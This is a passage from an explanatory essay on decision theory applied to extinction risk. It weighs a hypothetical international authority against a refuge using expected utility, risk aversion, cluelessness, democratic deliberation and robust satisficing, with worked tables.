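| International authority (invented) | 1 in 130 | Yes | Yes |
| Refuge (invented) | 1 in 230 | Yes | Yes |
| One more AI safety researcher | 1 in 100,000 | No | Yes |
| Defence against extinction-level asteroids | 1 in 2 million | No | Yes |
| $1,000 for AI safety research | 1 in 600 million | No | Yes |
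| Cutting risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point | 1 in 10^20 | No | No |

Only the last row resembles Pascal's mugging. That row comes from Bostrom, who argued that even such a small reduction would be worth more than saving a billion lives. Large programmes mostly involve ordinary probabilities, and asteroid defence is the main exception.

Individual donors, by contrast, would give nothing if each ignored the tiny effect of their own gift, even though a million gifts of $1,000 would raise $1 billion and lower the risk by about 0.17 percentage points. *Summary: Tiny Probabilities and the Value of the Far Future* describes a paper in which Petra Kosonen accepts that ignoring small probabilities protects people from Pascal's mugging, but argues that the case for giving priority to the far future still holds.

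Buffon's limit also has to apply to the total probability of a catastrophe. A 1% risk over a century is only about 1 in 3.7 million per day, so someone who applied the limit to each day separately would ignore the danger.

Rejecting long shots can mean rejecting trades that look well worth the risk. Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives 10 years but has only a 99.9% chance of working. He then offers 100 years for another 0.1% cut in the probability, and so on. Each swap multiplies the prize by ten and looks well worth the small extra risk. After 50,000 swaps, the ticket is good for 10^50,000 years, but its chance of working is below 1 in 10^21, so the person will almost certainly die that night.

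Anyone who wants to avoid this result has to either refuse a swap at some point or deny that a series of improvements must end in something better than the start. Refusing means accepting that no prize, however large, could make up for one slight fall in probability, a position Beckstead and Thomas call timidity.

The most natural justification for timidity is that value has an upper limit. But if the limit applies to all the good lives in the universe, the value of saving humanity depends on how many happy creatures live in distant galaxies, because their lives may already bring the total close to the limit. Hayden Wilkinson's *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022) similarly argues that people who reject fanaticism may have to study ancient India before deciding what to do today, even when they already know which option they would prefer whatever they discovered.

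Accepting every long shot, a position called fanaticism, is no easier to defend. Beckstead and Thomas show that it conflicts with plausible principles about when one gamble is better than another, and that it leads people to prefer any chance of an infinite reward, however small, to any finite reward that is certain. Russell found neither of the two main arguments for fanaticism persuasive, because the general principles behind them are also inconsistent with fanaticism.

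This dispute does not affect the choice between the authority and the refuge, since both have well over a 1 in 1,000 chance of preventing a catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp object that pointing to high probabilities only sidesteps the problem, and suggest a plausibility threshold to avoid funding work on highly improbable dangers. Such a threshold would exclude some speculative risks, but at 1 in 10,000 it would also exclude asteroid defence, which has some of the best evidence in the field.

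### Aversion to risk

In *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew (2022) argues that a person who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes might prefer not to prevent extinction, because if humanity survives, its future might be long and miserable. A probability of 1 in 10 million is central to this argument.

Pettigrew used a decision theory developed by the philosopher Lara Buchak. Instead of weighting each outcome by its probability alone, the theory ranks the outcomes and adjusts the weights with a function *r*. The weight of an outcome is

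*r*(probability of doing at least this well) − *r*(probability of doing better)

If *r*(*p*) = *p*, this is ordinary expected utility. With *r*(*p*) = *p*^1.5, bad outcomes count for more and good ones for less. Someone with this moderate aversion to risk would value 35 units of a good for certain about as much as a 50% chance of 100 units. The table shows its effect on Pettigrew's four futures, whose values he measured in years of extremely happy life.

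| Future | Value | Probability | Risk-averse weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10^19 | 0.001% | 0.000003% |
| Middling | 10^11 | 99% | 98.5% |
| Extinction within a century | 10^4 | 1% | 1.5% |
| Long and miserable | −10^19 | 0.00001% | 0.000015% |

The happy future is 100 times as likely as the miserable one, but the risk-averse rule gives it only about a fifth as much weight. Pettigrew assumed that preventing extinction makes the other three futures more likely in proportion to their current probabilities. Under expected utility, a donation that lowers the risk of extinction by 1 in 100,000 is worth about a billion happy years. Under the risk-averse rule, the same donation is worse than doing nothing, and donating to a hypothetical charity that works for a painless end to humanity is better than either.

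Pettigrew did not endorse that conclusion. He expected many readers to take it as a reason to reject one of the premises, and he was agnostic about which.

The result is also sensitive to a probability that nobody can estimate. If the chance of the miserable future is below about 1 in 24 million, instead of 1 in 10 million, the same risk-averse person should prevent extinction after all.

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, point out that there are ways to avoid a miserable future other than extinction. Whatever their attitude to risk, people should prefer to turn a miserable future into a happy or middling one, for example by making permanent totalitarianism less likely. Trying to hasten extinction could also backfire. Voluntary extinction would require everyone to stop having children, and violent methods such as war might leave survivors in the kind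 of future the risk-averse person fears.

The second part of Pettigrew's argument is meant to apply even to people who are not risk-averse. If a climber is leading several companions on a rope, and some of them would rather turn back than risk a fall, Pettigrew thinks the leader should turn back. The argument is that anyone who decides for others should likewise give extra weight to the cautious, and that since most people are cautious, decisions about humanity's future should be cautious too.

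Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent explains the climbing case better. They add that a decision may change who is born and how cautious those people are. For example, a couple might have a cautious child if they start a family now, which is a gamble, and a bold child if they wait, which is safe. The cautious child would have wanted them to wait and the bold one would have wanted them to gamble, so either choice is wrong by the standards of the child they have.

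Mogensen (2024) argues in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* that respecting people's attitudes to risk means working out how good a gamble is for each person and then combining the results. Pettigrew instead added up everyone's welfare in each future and applied risk aversion to the totals. The two methods can disagree even when the same people exist in every future. Mogensen also argues that it makes no sense to ask how good the gamble is for people who exist in only some of the futures, so respect for their attitudes cannot settle whether to prevent extinction.

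Risk aversion has a much smaller effect on the choice between the authority and the refuge. If the only possible outcomes are survival and extinction, it has no effect, because both rules favour whichever measure makes survival more likely. It can matter if some outcomes are worse than extinction. Suppose the authority's 2% side risk is a risk of permanent tyranny, and extinction has a value of 0 and survival a value of 1. Leaving cost aside, expected utility favours the authority if the value of tyranny is above −0.34. With Pettigrew's *r*, this threshold rises to −0.30. The change is small because survival is already likely, whereas Pettigrew's happy future had a chance of only 1 in 100,000.

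### Not knowing whether a measure helps or harms

Hilary Greaves distinguished two kinds of ignorance about consequences in *Cluelessness* (2016). Helping someone across a road slightly delays the traffic, which may change who meets whom and who is born centuries later. But nobody has a reason to expect those changes to be good rather than bad, so they cancel out in expectation. In the harder cases, which Greaves called complex cluelessness, people have reasons on both sides and no way to weigh them. For example, an international authority might prevent an engineered pandemic, but it might also make tyranny easier.

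One response is to use a range of probabilities instead of a single figure. Suppose that, across all the probabilities a funder considers reasonable, the authority's net effect runs from −1 (raising the risk by 1 percentage point) to +2 (lowering it by 2), and the refuge's from +0.2 to +0.6. Under a common rule called maximality, a funder may choose any option unless another is better on every reasonable set of probabilities. The refuge is better than doing nothing on every set, so the funder should not choose to do nothing. But if the authority is better than the refuge on some sets and worse on others, the funder may choose either.

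The two measures are not equally good in the ordinary sense. If they were, a small improvement to one would make it the better choice. Improving the authority by 0.1 points changes its range to −0.9 to +2.1, but the two remain unranked.

Two measures can sometimes be ranked even when their ranges overlap, because the same assumption may affect both. Suppose the authority lowers the risk by 2 points if the baseline is high and 0.5 if it is low, while the refuge lowers it by 0.6 if the baseline is high and 0.2 if it is low. The ranges overlap, but the authority lowers the risk more in both cases.

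In an earlier paper, *Maximal Cluelessness*, Andreas Mogensen argued that if we count long-run effects, maximality may not even favour giving to the Against Malaria Foundation over the Make-A-Wish Foundation, which grants wishes to seriously ill children.

Anthony DiGiovanni adds the problem of unawareness, which is that people cannot list every important consequence of a measure and only vaguely understand many of those they can list. An analyst can add a category for "everything else", but has little basis for judging whether the consequences in it are good or bad on average. This problem could also undermine the case for the refuge. If leaders became slightly more willing to risk war because they expected some people to survive, the refuge's range might start at −0.1 instead of +0.2, and doing nothing would become permissible again.

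The best reply is that people have to act anyway, and a rule that permits almost everything doesn't help them. Forecasters can also make useful judgements from vague evidence, as they did when they beat the public in the tournament. But those questions had answers within a few years, so the forecasters' success is weak support for precise estimates of effects over centuries. The ends of a range such as −1 to +2 are also guesses, so using ranges still requires guesswork.

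Jesse Clifton, DiGiovanni and colleagues have proposed bracketing, a rule for choosing actions by their effects on people, leaving out anyone for whom one cannot tell whether the action is good or bad. A funder who cannot tell how bed nets would affect future generations could then still buy them, because they clearly help people alive today. There would be almost no case for the refuge, since it saves only about four present lives in expectation for $5 billion. The authority would also fail under this rule if its effect on people alive now could be either good or bad.

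Bracketing makes decisions possible, but it may leave out nearly everyone an action affects. It can also give conflicting answers if there is more than one way to choose whom to set aside.

### Contested values and democratic control

Cremer and Kemp think the numbers also hide a disagreement about values. They object to what they call the techno-utopian approach, which combines maximising total well-being with hoping for enhanced "posthuman" lives and giving priority to the far future. By Bostrom's definition, a world that lived peacefully for a billion years but never developed advanced technology would have suffered an existential catastrophe. Cremer and Kemp doubt that most people would agree.

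Because of this disagreement, two analysts could agree on every forecast and still disagree about whether the authority does more good than harm. Suppose the authority has an additional 5% chance of permanently stopping technical progress without killing anyone. If that counts as a catastrophe, the side risk rises from 2% to 7%, and the authority raises the overall risk by 1.3 percentage points instead of lowering it by 0.77.

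Cremer and Kemp also worry about what governments would do in the name of preventing extinction. They cite a study of natural disasters in which governments that used more emergency powers had more deaths, even after allowing for severity. They criticise Bostrom's discussion of worldwide surveillance as a defence against dangerous inventions, because an authoritarian government could adopt it. They think bans and moratoriums deserve more attention, and cite a 1976 treaty that seems to have curtailed research on weather modification for military use.

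They recommend separating the study of how likely extinction is from the question of which futures are good, and putting policy proposals before assemblies of ordinary citizens. In the case of the authority, researchers would estimate the chances of extinction, tyranny and technical stagnation separately, and the assembly would decide how much each matters.

Defenders of expected utility can accept much of this. The method works with any set of values, including ones that count only people alive now, and a published estimate is easier to challenge than an official's unstated judgement. But this defence holds only if analysts state their values and other people have the power to reject the result.

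Cremer and Kemp also claim that democratic groups judge more accurately. They rely partly on work by Lu Hong and Scott Page, who showed that a diverse group can outperform a group of the best individual problem solvers. That result assumes that people recognise a better answer when someone finds it, which is doubtful for catastrophes that have never happened. An assembly also cannot include future generations, and a national one cannot consent on behalf of the rest of the world. These limits weaken the claim about accuracy more than the claim that people should have a say in the risks they bear.

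### Rules that need fewer probabilities

Planners who face deep uncertainty, in which experts cannot agree on the model or the probabilities, often use robust satisficing. Instead of looking for the measure with the highest expected value, they look for one that does acceptably well under many different assumptions. Robert Lempert and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, developed computer methods for this. A simple version has four steps:

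1. Decide what result would be acceptable.
2. Calculate each measure's result under many sets of assumptions.
3. Prefer the measure that is acceptable under the most sets.
4. Find out where it fails, redesign it and repeat the test.

Suppose a campaign group has to decide whether to promote the authority or the refuge, and governments would pay for either. The table gives the net risk reduction in percentage points under five sets of assumptions. "Largest regret" is the most risk reduction the group could lose by choosing that measure instead of the other.

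| Assumptions | Authority | Refuge |
|---|---|---|
| Original inputs | 0.77 | 0.43 |
| Baseline risk is 10%, not 20% | −0.31 | 0.22 |
| Timeliness of both is halved | −0.26 | 0.22 |
| Success probability of both is doubled | 2.83 | 0.86 |
| Authority's side risk is 4%, not 2% | −0.06 | 0.43 |
| **Average** | 0.59 | 0.43 |
| **Worst result** | −0.31 | 0.22 |
| **Largest regret** | 0.5 | 2.0 |

If all five sets are equally likely, expected utility favours the authority. Robust satisficing favours the refuge if the group requires a reduction of at least 0.2 points, because the refuge achieves this under all five sets and the authority under only two. If the group requires 0.5 points, the authority still meets this threshold under two sets but the refuge under only one, so the choice depends on the group's threshold.

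A funder who pays the full price can rank the refuge above the authority without knowing how likely each row is. The authority costs ten times as much, and the refuge lowers the risk by more per dollar in every row. This ranking applies only to the first refuge.

Redesigning the authority may be the most useful step. It does badly when the danger is small or its own side risk is high. Suppose weaker powers would cut its success probability from 50% to 40% and its side risk from 2% to 1%. With the original inputs, both designs would lower the risk by 0.77 points, so an analyst who looked only at those inputs would miss that the redesign improves the worst result from −0.31 to −0.07 points.

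In *Tough Enough?* (2022), Mogensen and David Thorstad raised two difficulties for robust satisficing. One is that the rule may depend on hidden probabilities, since counting the cases in which a measure succeeds makes sense only if the cases deserve similar weight. In the example, if two minor variations of the optimistic fourth row were added, the authority would reach 0.5 points in four cases out of seven, even though nobody had learned anything new.

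Mogensen and Thorstad also asked why anyone should settle for an acceptable result, since a planner who values robustness could still prefer the better of two measures that both meet the standard. They considered defences of robust satisficing from decision theory and from voting theory, where each set of assumptions can be treated as a voter who approves or rejects each measure. Robust satisficing is therefore a reasonable way to test measures, but planners still have to judge which assumptions deserve attention.

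Maximin is simpler and more cautious. The planner finds the worst result for each measure and chooses the measure whose worst result is best. In the table, that measure is the refuge. The planner has to look for the worst case among the sets of assumptions, not among the final outcomes, because humanity could die out under either measure, which would make their worst outcomes the same.

Maximin also lets a single pessimistic assumption decide the choice. Adding a row in which the refuge has a side risk of 1% lowers the refuge's worst result to −0.21, and maximin then favours promoting neither measure. Minimising the largest regret is less cautious and favours the authority, because choosing the refuge could mean missing a further reduction of almost 2 points.

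The group could also divide its effort. If the chance of adoption is proportional to effort, allocating about four-fifths to the authority and the rest to the refuge reduces the largest regret from 0.5 to about 0.4 points. Expected utility favours dividing the effort only if returns diminish, and maximin still favours the refuge alone.

Spreading effort across several measures is safest when the ones that fail do no harm, because side risks add up. Ten measures that each have an independent side risk of 0.5% have a combined risk of almost 5%, more than the authority could bear on its own.
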